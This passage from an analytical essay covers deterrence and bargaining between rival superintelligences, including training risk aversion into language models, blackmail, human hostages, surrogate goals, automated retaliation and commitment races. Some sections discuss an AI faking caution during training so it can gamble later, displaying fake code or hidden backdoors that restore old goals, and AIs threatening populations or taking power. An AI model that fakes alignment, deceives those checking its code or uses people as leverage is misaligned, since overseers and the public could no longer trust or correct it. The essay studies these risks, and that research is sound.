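Too much caution would cause a different problem, because a very risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. In a standoff, such an AI might make a long series of small, nearly riskless encroachments that never justify a war.

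The proposal faces a further problem when a state commands the superintelligence, because the recommended caution applies only to the AI's own wealth. Thornley and MacAskill point out that hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that make them bolder with the fund's money, and developers could do the same with AI. This would make the AI more useful, but a risk-averse superintelligence could then faithfully plan a reckless government's first strike. A government might also avoid training that made its AI more cautious in a crisis, since the side willing to run more risk can prevail over a stronger rival.

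### Would trained caution last?

Developers can train an AI on small gambles, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to much higher ones. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to make cautious choices in low-stakes gambles, then asked it about gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, in which one option stood for cooperating with humans. The model chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training on worked examples. Other training methods reached 52% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. Most deterrence arguments depend on a rival holding back nearly every time,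 since a single attack may be decisive.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes a risk-averse character in the first person and trains models to behave like it. The results varied a great deal by model family. Google's Gemma models did almost as well as copies of themselves that were shown the description, but Alibaba's Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. When the format of the questions changed, the best Qwen models made the intended choice 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the standard format. When given no menu of options, models trained on that format often staked their whole budget on the gamble, which suggests they had learned how to answer one type of question but little about caution. The larger Gemma model was too cautious in every close case.

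The character training also made all four models more inclined to prefer short-term rewards. That might be a defect in an assistant, but it could make a rival easier to deter, because retaliation would hurt an impatient agent more. This is speculative, since the shift appeared in questionnaire answers from fairly small models. The two experiments are also not fully independent, because Thornley coauthored both.

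Evidence is mixed on how risk-averse today's models are without special training. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. But *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones. Many of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, seem to calculate the expected payoffs and choose the larger. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues used even-odds gambles and did not test tiny chances of extreme outcomes, which matter most for deterrence. They also caution that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

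An AI could also fake caution during training because it wants to gamble later. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this would defeat their plan if the AI already valued vast resources and understood that it was in training. They are cautiously optimistic that developers can make the AI risk-averse before both are true, because the utility function is simple, trainers can tell exactly which choice it recommends, and many degrees of risk aversion would be enough. The AI's other goals also matter little. An AI that wants paperclips would be tolerable if it considered another billion hardly worth fighting for. These are good reasons to run the experiments, but they don't establish how much a rival should rely on the result. The rival would also need evidence that the other side had carried out the training at all.

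### Threatening a cautious AI

The fear of loss that makes an AI easy to deter may also make it easy to blackmail. Suppose a foreign power tells a risk-averse AI to betray its developers or lose everything in a strike on its data centers. The AI doesn't care much about the size of any reward, so it might obey to avoid the worst outcome.

Defenders of risk-averse AI reply that its developers can make a competing threat. They can stop its pay if it betrays them, they can watch it more closely than an outsider can, and they may have a long record of keeping their word. The AI also has to consider that the foreign message might be a test. What matters is how strongly each side's actions depend on the AI's choice. Let $E$ be the event that the blackmailer carries out its threat and $F$ the event that the AI can't soften the damage, perhaps because its developers refuse to help. The worst outcome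 requires both. If they are independent given its choice, an AI trying to avoid that outcome gives in when

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{refuse})}{P(E \mid \text{give in})} > \frac{P(F \mid \text{give in})}{P(F \mid \text{refuse})}$$

If the blackmailer is twice as likely to strike after the AI refuses as after it gives in, the left side is 2. If the AI is three times as likely to be left without help after giving in as after refusing, the right side is 3, and the AI refuses. Only these ratios matter, not the absolute size of the probabilities.

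The reply is weakest when nobody can soften the harm. $F$ is then certain whatever the AI does, the right side falls to 1, and the AI gives in to any threat that depends even slightly on its behavior. Developers could promise to compensate an AI that reports blackmail, but they couldn't compensate it for the destruction of everything it values. The reply is also more convincing when the threat comes from an outsider with uncertain powers than from an equal superintelligence, which might watch the AI closely and have a demonstrated ability to strike.

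A related objection is that in a war with a single winner, resources may be useful only for winning. An AI with a bounded goal could then still take risks like the convex agent, because resources just short of what it needs to win would be nearly worthless to it. Supporters answer that even a small chance of using resources to soften a defeat would restore its caution. But such a war is one of the main possibilities between two superintelligences on one planet, and the loser may have no resources left to soften its defeat.

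### Goals that aren't about resources

Almost any ambitious goal takes energy, matter and computers, so destroying industry would hurt most ambitious agents. How much it would hurt an agent depends on how much of these the agent needs. An AI whose goal takes only 1% of the world's resources loses nothing if retaliation destroys 98% of them. It also gains nothing by conquest, so its rival has little to deter unless the AI comes to see the rival as a threat to its 1%.

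Whether retaliation would deter an AI depends partly on its goals. If it wants to preserve a particular archive or forest, a rival can threaten to destroy something that, unlike industry, cannot be rebuilt. An AI that only wants some event to happen once, such as the proof of a theorem, has nothing left to lose after it happens. An AI that cares only about the next hour might attack for an immediate gain if retaliation would take a day to arrive. If an AI only wants its rival not to exist, losing resources matters to it only insofar as the loss makes it more likely to fail, so the rival has to rely on denial.

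A rival could instead threaten to create something the AI hates. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and wants to prevent red ones, with a constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility function over the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Its utility has a ceiling of 1 but no floor. Two thousand red paperclips give it a utility of about minus 485 million, so it would give up a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A threat to make that many red paperclips would be enough to deter it, or to extort almost anything from it.

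To threaten an AI with something it hates, a rival has to know what that is. An AI that hides its goals protects itself from extortion but is also harder to deter, since the rival can only threaten its resources and hope they matter to it. If the AI hates suffering, carrying out the threat would mean making third parties suffer.

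## Human populations as hostages and as bystanders

Nuclear deterrence already threatens third parties, because a retaliatory strike on a city mostly kills people who had no say in the original attack. Cities are easy targets for a damaged force, and nearly every government cares about losing them. By the late 1960s, McNamara's Pentagon estimated that it needed the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

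Holding populations hostage deters an attack only if those populations stay exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, which left most of their citizens unprotected.

A government that didn't care about its cities could ignore a threat to destroy them and still threaten its rival's cities. An autonomous superintelligence might be this indifferent to people, in which case threats against populations would deter only its rival.

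### The dispute over threatening innocent people

Most philosophers and theologians who wrote about nuclear deterrence agreed that destroying a city in revenge would be wrong. They disagreed about whether that also makes it wrong to threaten to do so. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road accidents by tying babies to the bumpers of cars, which would be monstrous even if it worked. The philosopher Michael Walzer replied that people under a nuclear threat, unlike the babies, can go about their lives as usual. He still thought the threat was immoral, but believed states might have to make it until they found another way to be safe.

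Many critics relied on the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Gregory Kavka, another philosopher, argued in 1978 that deterrence is an exception, because a leader forms the intention to retaliate in order to avoid ever having to act on it. If this is likely to prevent a terrible war, Kavka thought, forming the intention can be right even though acting on it would be wrong. Critics answer that the leader must still become someone prepared to kill millions. A leader could bluff instead, but the crews who would launch the missiles would still have to intend to launch them.

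### Four pairings

A superintelligence that makes a threat may or may not care about people, and so may its target.

| Threatener | Target | What it can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about people | Cares about people | Industry and computers, and people it doesn't itself care about |
| Cares about people | Indifferent | Industry and computers |
| Indifferent | Cares about people | Industry, computers and people |
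| Indifferent | Indifferent | Industry and computers |

Two state-commanded superintelligences can threaten each other's cities, as nuclear powers do, if each protects only its own state's citizens. If both care about everyone, killing people would hurt the one making the threat as much as its target, so each would find such a threat hard to believe.

If only one of two rival superintelligences cares about people, the indifferent one can threaten to harm them, and the other has no equivalent threat to make. The indifferent one can also put its data centers under cities, so that any attack on the data centers kills people its rival wants to protect. If both are indifferent, neither gains leverage by threatening people, but neither has a reason to spare them.

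Suppose two equal rival AIs each hold half the world's resources and value them linearly. Either could attack and be certain to win, but retaliation would destroy a quarter of the world's resources, and there is a 30% chance that the war would kill all humans. An AI that is indifferent to human survival attacks, because it would end up with three-quarters of the resources instead of half. Suppose the other AI values human survival as much as all the world's resources, and count each as 1. Peace is then worth 1.5 to it (0.5 for resources plus 1 for human survival) and war is worth 1.45 (0.75 plus 0.7), so it does not attack.

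This concern for human survival also makes the AI easier to coerce. If it thinks that refusing a demand carries a 20% chance that its rival will kill everyone, and that yielding carries none, it will give up as much as a fifth of the world's resources, which is 40% of what it has. An AI indifferent to human survival would give up nothing to avoid that risk. Baumann makes a similar point in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, where he suggests that the most effective threat against an AI system that learns what humans want and tries to provide it might be to kill people.

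Hostages are useful only while they are alive. A superintelligence that killed everyone would lose its leverage and face a rival with no reason for restraint. It could kill some people and threaten the rest, but each killing would reduce its leverage.

### Protecting people or refusing to pay

An AI that cares about people could try to protect them with shelters, vaccines and better defenses. Switzerland has shelter places for practically its whole population, so part of this is possible without a superintelligence. But people can't be restored from backup, and a shelter stocked for a few weeks doesn't help if nobody can grow food afterwards. Protecting people also removes the rival's hostages, so the rival may see it as preparation for a first strike.

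In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) doubts that good AI systems could protect the world in many scenarios. Attack may take fewer resources than defense, and humans may not trust a good AI enough to let it do what defense requires.

The AI could also refuse to yield to any threat. A rival certain of this would gain nothing by threatening it, but the rival has to be very nearly certain. Suppose the rival gains 10 if the AI yields, and loses 1 if the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat. Making the threat is worthwhile if the chance of yielding is above about 9%. If the rival loses only 0.1 by killing people, a 1% chance is enough.

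Once the AI has refused, the rival gains nothing by carrying out its threat. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes in its research agenda that the threat may still be believable if the rival has a reputation to keep or has committed itself in advance. If both sides commit themselves before learning what the other has done, the rival carries out the threat and people die. Baumann adds that a policy of refusal hurts anyone who profits from threats, so they may punish the AI for adopting it.

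### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives the rival something harmless to threaten instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the name a year later. It would work like this:

1. An AI that cares about people is given a second goal: to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters in diameter. This is Baumann's example, and he chose it because nobody would make such a sphere by accident.
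2. The AI proves to its rival that it dreads the sphere as much as it dreads the deaths the rival might threaten.
3. The rival threatens to make the sphere, which now works as well as threatening to kill people and is slightly cheaper.
4. The AI yields or refuses exactly as often as it would have before.
5. If it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the world has an odd piece of platinum in it and nobody has died.

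The AI still loses whatever it gives up by yielding, but the rival loses nothing from the change and has no reason to resist it.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to build the fourth step into language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the model's owner, and an equally costly surrogate threat to burn $100. The model was supposed to give in to both equally often. Instructing it to do so worked badly, but two other methods worked much better. One trained the model on its own answers to the ordinary threats. The other used three separate conversations, in which the model identified a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary one, and answered the translation without being told where it came from.

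The team also checked whether the prospect of burning money affected the models' choices when nobody was threatening them. Across 1,216 such scenarios, the three-conversation method changed their choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The models were older ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and could only give in or refuse. The experiment didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless target.

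A real rival might not switch, because it would have to believe that the AI has the surrogate goal. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, explains why convincing it is hard. Observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does, and they would see the AI saving people every day but never doing anything about platinum spheres. If the AI spent resources guarding against the spheres, the goal would be more believable, but this would get in the way of its real work. Inspecting the AI's code might solve the problem, if the rival could understand it.

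Carrying out a threat against the surrogate must also cost the rival about as much as carrying out one against people. Baumann's sphere would weigh about 880 kilograms and cost tens of millions of dollars, so a rival that could release a pathogen for less would threaten to do that instead. The AI could choose a cheaper surrogate, but it would then face more threats. It would also have to guess how much each threat would cost its rival, which the rival has good reason to keep secret.

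Once the AI really dreads the sphere, it has a reason to protect its goal of avoiding the sphere with another surrogate goal, then to protect that one with another, and so on. Each surrogate has to be a little easier to threaten than the last, so the AI may end up giving away much more than it would have with a single surrogate. To prevent this, Baumann suggests making the AI care about keeping its modified goals.

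In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni worries that making conflict safer will encourage greedier bargaining. An AI that would have demanded 50% of a disputed resource might demand 60% if it expects failed negotiations to end harmlessly. Its rival should then agree to make conflict safer only with evidence that the AI's demands haven't risen, which requires knowing what it would have demanded otherwise. DiGiovanni also describes how developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals. If they forbid their AI to change its values without human approval and a war kills all the humans, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal.

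Even a perfect surrogate goal would deflect only threats. A rival that destroys a city because it wants the land, or because a command post is underneath, gains from the destruction itself and would gain nothing by destroying a platinum sphere instead. DiGiovanni describes a related arrangement that covers more cases, in which rivals who fail to agree simulate the war and honor the result, but the loser would have to hand over its resources while its real weapons still worked.

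### When the economy no longer needs its citizens

Governments protect their people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If people produce half of a country's output, killing a tenth of them cuts output by about 5%. If people produce only 2% because machines do the rest, the same deaths cut it by 0.2%. Leaders safe in bunkers might then take risks with their citizens' lives that they wouldn't take today. They might seize disputed resources and dare the other side to respond, though they probably wouldn't start a nuclear war on purpose.

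Leaders' economic need for their people has never been the only restraint on risking those people's lives, and it has sometimes been a weak one. In 1957, when China's economy depended almost entirely on human labor, Mao told communist leaders in Moscow that if a nuclear war killed half of humanity, the other half would survive and the world would become socialist. Democracies spend enormous sums on retired people, who produce little but can vote. Leaders also have families and friends, and may not want their citizens to die.

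The worry is therefore most convincing for a dictatorship that has also automated its army and police, since its citizens could neither vote the leader out nor rebel. A rival might still deter that leader by targeting data centers and bunkers instead of cities. This is extrapolation, because no country's economy can run without its people.

### Bystanders

People could also die in a war without being targeted. Data centers share electricity grids with hospitals and water pumps, so a superintelligence's attack on its rival's power supply would cut them off too. Fires would also put smoke into the air people breathe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other scientists think much less soot would rise high enough to do this.

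An AI that cares about people would have to avoid weapons that ruin farmland or spread disease. An indifferent rival could use them freely and might prefer them, because they would do more harm to what its enemy values than to its own machines.

Preparing for war might endanger people even if no war followed. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If the rivals' combined industry started at that level and doubled every year, it would release about 1,300 terawatts of heat after six years. That is roughly as much heating as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air now causes. Solar panels on the ground would add less, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. The rivals might agree to limit the heat if it damaged their own equipment, but machines can tolerate temperatures that would kill crops.

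### One superintelligence or several?

Despite these dangers, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it is aligned, whereas if a large population of AIs survives, about 10% of them will be. Humans might also join coalitions with AIs that don't share their values, as small states do with larger ones.

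The thought experiment relies on there being many AIs. If each of 20 AIs has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, there is an 88% chance that at least one is. With only two AIs, the chance is 81% that neither is aligned, 18% that exactly one is, and 1% that both are. The chances may not be independent, since developers copy each other's methods. If all the AIs turn out the same way, having more of them doesn't improve the odds. The coalition argument is also weaker if humans have nothing the AIs need.

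Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long, indecisive war could make humanity a "civilian casualty" even if many of the AIs were aligned. They concede that if such a war is likely enough, it might be safer to gamble on a single AI. Suppose humanity survives with two rival AIs whenever at least one is aligned and they avoid such a war. Two are then safer than one only if the chance of war is below about 47%. This assumption favors two rivals, because in most of the cases it counts as survival, a single aligned AI faces an indifferent one that could hold humanity hostage.

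## Automatic retaliation and doomsday machines

A superintelligence can deter its rival only if the rival believes it would carry out its threat, whether the threat is to destroy people or industry. As with nuclear weapons, the rival may doubt this because retaliation wouldn't restore what the first strike destroyed. Retaliation could even leave the victim worse off, by spreading fallout or provoking another attack on whatever is left.

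An attacker may hold back even if it isn't sure its target would retaliate. If retaliation would do 100 units of damage and the attacker puts the chance at 10%, the threat deters any attack that would gain it less than 10 units. Nuclear powers benefit from this doubt, because nobody can rule out that a president would retaliate out of anger or duty. A rival that could read and understand a superintelligence's code might be able to rule out retaliation.

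### Can it be rational to carry out the threat?

Suppose a country has a 10% chance of being attacked in a crisis, and a sincere threat to retaliate would cut that to 1%. It would lose 100 units in an attack and another 20 if it retaliated. Its expected loss is 1.2 with the threat and 10 without it, so before the crisis it should intend to retaliate. After an attack, however, retaliating would raise its loss from 100 to 120. It could avoid having to retaliate by bluffing, but this would work only if the rival's spies didn't find out.

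Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, defended forming an intention to retaliate, but argued that a rational and morally good agent can't form it just by deciding to, because it already knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate if attacked. It would first have to become a worse agent, for example one that cares more about revenge than about innocent people. Kavka concluded that deliberately corrupting oneself can sometimes be right.

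In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) discusses another of Kavka's puzzles, one that doesn't involve morality. A wealthy scholar offers to pay someone a million dollars at midnight if she sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin causes a day of misery but no lasting harm, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks it. Kavka thought drinking it would be irrational by morning, which makes it hard for a rational person to form the intention at all. Gauthier thinks a rational person drinks it, because she ends up ill but much better off than if she had never made the commitment.

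In 1984 he had defended nuclear retaliation in a similar way, arguing that if it is rational to adopt a threat, it is rational to carry it out. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agreed that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, sided with Kavka and judged the threat and the act separately.

By 1994 Gauthier had changed his mind about threats. The toxin drinker is better off for having made her commitment, even after she carries it out. But the country in the example loses 120 by retaliating, which is more than it would have lost if it had never made the threat. A general policy of making threats can still be rational if the gains from threats that work exceed the losses from those that fail, as when a firm answers every rival's price cut with one of its own. But nothing could make up for carrying out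 a threat that destroys the agent. In his later view, a rational agent can't sincerely make such a threat, even when it would be the agent's best protection.

On Kavka's view, and on Gauthier's later one, a rational victim can't simply resolve to retaliate whatever the consequences. It has to hand the decision to something else. Kavka mentions people known to want revenge, machines programmed to retaliate, and a future self with different values.

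### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, described an extreme form of automatic retaliation in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would monitor sensors across the United States and set off the device if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

Kahn wasn't proposing to build a doomsday machine. He thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. The machine could meet most of these criteria better than ordinary forces, but nobody could control it once it was running. If it failed even once, through a malfunction or because an enemy misjudged it, everyone would die.

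A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an ordinary nuclear war would kill 10% of humanity and has a 1% chance of breaking out each year. A doomsday machine cuts that chance to 0.1%, but any war that does break out kills everyone. The expected loss is 0.1% of humanity a year in both cases, so the machine prevents nine wars out of ten without reducing expected deaths. Any chance that a false alarm triggers the machine makes it worse than having none. The calculation also treats extinction as only ten times as bad as losing a tenth of humanity, although extinction would rule out all future generations.

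The case against automation is weaker if the computer controls an ordinary arsenal. If a false alarm would kill the same 10% as a war, and automation again cuts the yearly chance of war from 1% to 0.1%, automation saves lives as long as false alarms happen in fewer than 0.9% of years. But the system's owner couldn't learn this from experience, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 330 years without a false alarm. Engineers could simulate attacks and faults instead, but they might leave out a fault that would cause a false alarm.

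### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a less extreme system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and could no longer communicate with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

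Perimeter was only partly automatic, because a person still had to decide whether to launch. Most public knowledge of it comes from interviews with former Soviet officers, and outsiders can't check the details. It entered service in the mid-1980s and may still be active in some form. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia has not.

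The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet doomsday machine destroys the world before its owners have announced that it exists. A secret machine can cause a catastrophe by mistake just as easily as a public one, and it deters nobody. But Perimeter may have had another purpose, which required only the Soviet leaders to know about it. Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, said it was meant to restrain hotheads in Moscow, since leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning.

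Schwartz and Horowitz call Perimeter fundamentally defensive in their August 2026 commentary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They worry more about an aggressor using automation to protect a conquest.

### Would automation help an aggressor?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with surveys in Britain. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when it detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

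The first survey had 800 members of the public and the second had about 1,060. Each person in these two surveys read one version. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. In the third, 117 members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
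| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference, about 39% either way |
| Support for defying it | Lower | No clear difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. But 42% to 47% supported defying it, depending on the version. Among the MPs, a difference of nine percentage points is only about ten people.

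Oddly, automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it. The MPs may also have thought that such an unusual threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters. The commentary's simpler summary, that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, fits the first public sample, but the MPs did not find automated threats more credible.

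Respondents were told that the machine was on, so the surveys don't test the hardest step for an aggressor, which is convincing NATO of this in a real crisis. Still, the results suggest that a machine for protecting a country could also protect what the country has seized, so a rival can't assume that its owner only wants to be safe.

### Giving an AI a reason to retaliate

An AI might be able to rewrite its values overnight and show the result to an enemy, which human leaders can't do. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, build on computer scientist Steve Omohundro's suggestion that an AI could add a term to its goals that rewards revenge even when retaliating sets back its other goals. The AI would accept the change because its old goals would gain more from preventing attacks than it expected them to lose from retaliation.

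In the earlier example, the AI loses 100 if it is attacked and another 20 if it retaliates. If its reward for retaliating is below 20, it will be unwilling to retaliate. If the reward is above 120, it gains overall from being attacked and retaliating, so it has a reason to provoke an attack. Even a reward between 20 and 120 gives it a reason to treat a doubtful warning as a real attack, because the reward is larger than the loss from retaliating.

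Miller and colleagues also describe an AI that makes itself dislike breaking its word. A penalty above 20 for failing to retaliate would be enough, and a larger one wouldn't make the AI want an attack. But the AI would then have a reason to overlook ambiguous evidence of an attack. Its designers would also have to define an attack in advance, and a rival could try to stay just short of that definition, for example with a cyberattack that slows half the AI's data centers.

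The AI could instead keep its own goals and build a successor that controls the weapons and follows fixed instructions. It could also adopt Gauthier's 1984 rule of carrying out any threat that was worth making. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts changes to an AI's values and to how it makes decisions as commitments.

The ability to rewrite its own goals also makes reputation a weaker reason for an AI to keep its promises, because an AI that breaks one could later rewrite itself so that others trust it again. Miller and colleagues add that once everyone knows an AI could make itself honest, rivals will take its failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty.

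### Is the code on display the code that runs?

An AI could prove its intentions by showing its code. If it wanted to keep some of the code private, the rivals could agree on a program that reads each AI's code and reports only that AI's goals. But the AI would do best by appearing vengeful while staying free not to retaliate, so its rival has good reason to suspect that the code is fake.

Some computers contain a chip that signs a digital fingerprint of each program the computer loads. The rival could compare this fingerprint with that of the code it has read, but it would have to trust the chip. To reduce that problem, the two sides could make a large batch of chips together, take some apart at random, and use the rest.

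The rival could also run its own copy of the code, give it the same inputs as the real system, and compare the outputs. Matching outputs would show that the two programs behave alike in peacetime, but a fake could match for years and still respond differently to a real attack. Miller and colleagues discuss a hidden mechanism that would later restore an AI's old goals, possibly without the AI's knowledge. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain simple machine-learning models can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the model.

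The program shown to the rival must also be the one that controls the weapons. To confirm this, the rival would have to trace the connection from the computer to each weapon, which could reveal where the hidden forces are. If a government commands the AI, the rival must also check that no official can switch the machine off, but most governments would want someone to have that power.

Showing a rival the code that controls retaliation lets it verify the threat, but also lets it search for an attack that wouldn't trigger a response. A short, simple program is much easier to verify than a superintelligence that judges each case for itself, but it is also easier to get around.

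An AI that can prove what it says may also be unable to hide a weakness by keeping quiet. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an AI guards a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one. If it can't tell which it faces, it only raids the surrounding fields. An AI known never to lie will announce when its castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one. Similarly, once a superintelligence could prove that it had a working retaliation machine, its failure to do so would give its rival reason to suspect that it didn't have one.

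Verification doesn't have to be perfect, because a rival may hold back even if it only thinks the machine is probably real.

### Commitment races

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. If both do this at the same moment, they crash.

Two AIs dividing 100 units of resources could face the same problem. Each can stay flexible or bind itself to demand 60:

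| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 50 each | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A binds itself | A gets 60, B gets 40 | War, and both get nothing |

If A can see that B has already bound itself, A should accept 40. If A can't see whether B has, its choice depends on $b$, the chance that B has bound itself. A gets $60(1-b)$ on average by binding itself and $50-10b$ by staying flexible, so binding itself is better when $b$ is below 20%. If each AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has bound itself, perhaps because each thinks it is the faster of the two, both bind themselves and go to war.

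The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of what they are bargaining over, and can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. If each picks a random moment in the same day and verification takes an hour, there is an 8% chance that both commit before either can verify the other's commitment. Cutting the delay to a minute reduces this to about 0.1%. But an AI that wants to commit first won't pick a random moment, and both may rush to commit as soon as they can, when they know least about each other.

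If a rival knows that an AI will cancel its demand when the rival makes an incompatible one, the rival can make a high demand and wait for the AI to give way. Each AI might therefore prefer a commitment it can't cancel, even though being able to cancel might seem safer.

### Conditional commitments

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes what AIs might do before they are fully committed. Each AI eventually chooses a program that decides what to demand and what to do if the talks fail, and this program can take into account what the other AI's program would do. For example, a program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if refused.

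Until both programs are fixed and known, an AI can make partial commitments, gather information or develop better ways to commit. It can also refuse to look at its rival's commitments. If the rival knows this, it can't influence the AI by committing first. But the rival may stop looking too, and then both may commit without seeing what the other has done.

Conditional programs allow a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands 50% of the influence and B demands 80%. If they can't agree, both will try to take over, and B will also set off a doomsday device.

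Each AI could keep its demand but add a clause to its program saying that if the other program has the same clause and their demands are incompatible, the AIs will fight without the device. If using the device would leave both with nothing, and a fight without it is worth 30 to each on average, the clause gains each AI an average of 30 when their demands are incompatible and changes nothing when they are compatible. The AIs don't have to agree on what division is fair, and B can still threaten to use the device against a rival without the clause.

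As with surrogate goals, both AIs benefit only if safer conflict doesn't lead them to demand more. If war in the game of chicken above is worth 30 to each side instead of 0, an AI gains by binding itself when the chance that its rival has done so is below 50%, up from 20%. When each binds itself with exactly that probability, neither gains by changing its behavior, and the chance of war rises from 4% to 25%. Because both bind themselves more often, each gets 45 on average, down from 48. Researchers haven't settled how an AI could show that the clause hasn't raised its demands.

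DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. Rivals that can't verify each other's code would meet neither condition. He expects safe Pareto improvements to remain useful without these assumptions, but his model doesn't test this.

### Threatening the long-run future

A patient AI that could rebuild after losing 99% of its industry might not fear a machine that destroyed only industry. It would have more reason to fear one that could destroy everything it hoped to gain later. The most extreme proposal is to trigger vacuum decay. Measurements of the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of the lower state could form, expand at almost the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.

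If the physics is right, the expected wait for this to happen naturally is far longer than the age of the universe. Nobody knows whether any technology could cause it. Cosmic ray collisions haven't set it off, even at much higher energies than particle accelerators can reach, so a more powerful accelerator probably wouldn't be enough.

The bubble would destroy almost everything that a spacecraft leaving at the same time could have reached, so waiting wouldn't help the attacker recover. Even so, an AI that valued resources linearly and was certain to defeat an equal rival would attack if it thought the device had less than a 50% chance of going off. The defender couldn't test the device without destroying itself. It could only show its calculations, which a rival superintelligence might be able to check.

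As with scorched earth, the threat is more believable from a defender that expects to lose everything. But the defender might still care about bystanders, distant civilizations or some of what the victor would build, which would give it a strong reason not to use the device. A false alarm would also be worse than one from Kahn's machine, because the device would destroy other planets as well as the Earth.

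A defender might instead launch self-replicating probes that waste the fuel of stars before the attacker can use it. This wouldn't require unknown physics, although nobody has built such a probe. Probes with a head start would stay ahead of anything traveling at the same speed or slower, including the defender's own ships. After a false alarm, the defender could send a radio signal to call them back. If it waited a year and the probes traveled at 99% of the speed of light, the signal would take 99 years to catch them, and by then they could have reached stars 99 light-years away.

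## Identifying who carried out a covert attack

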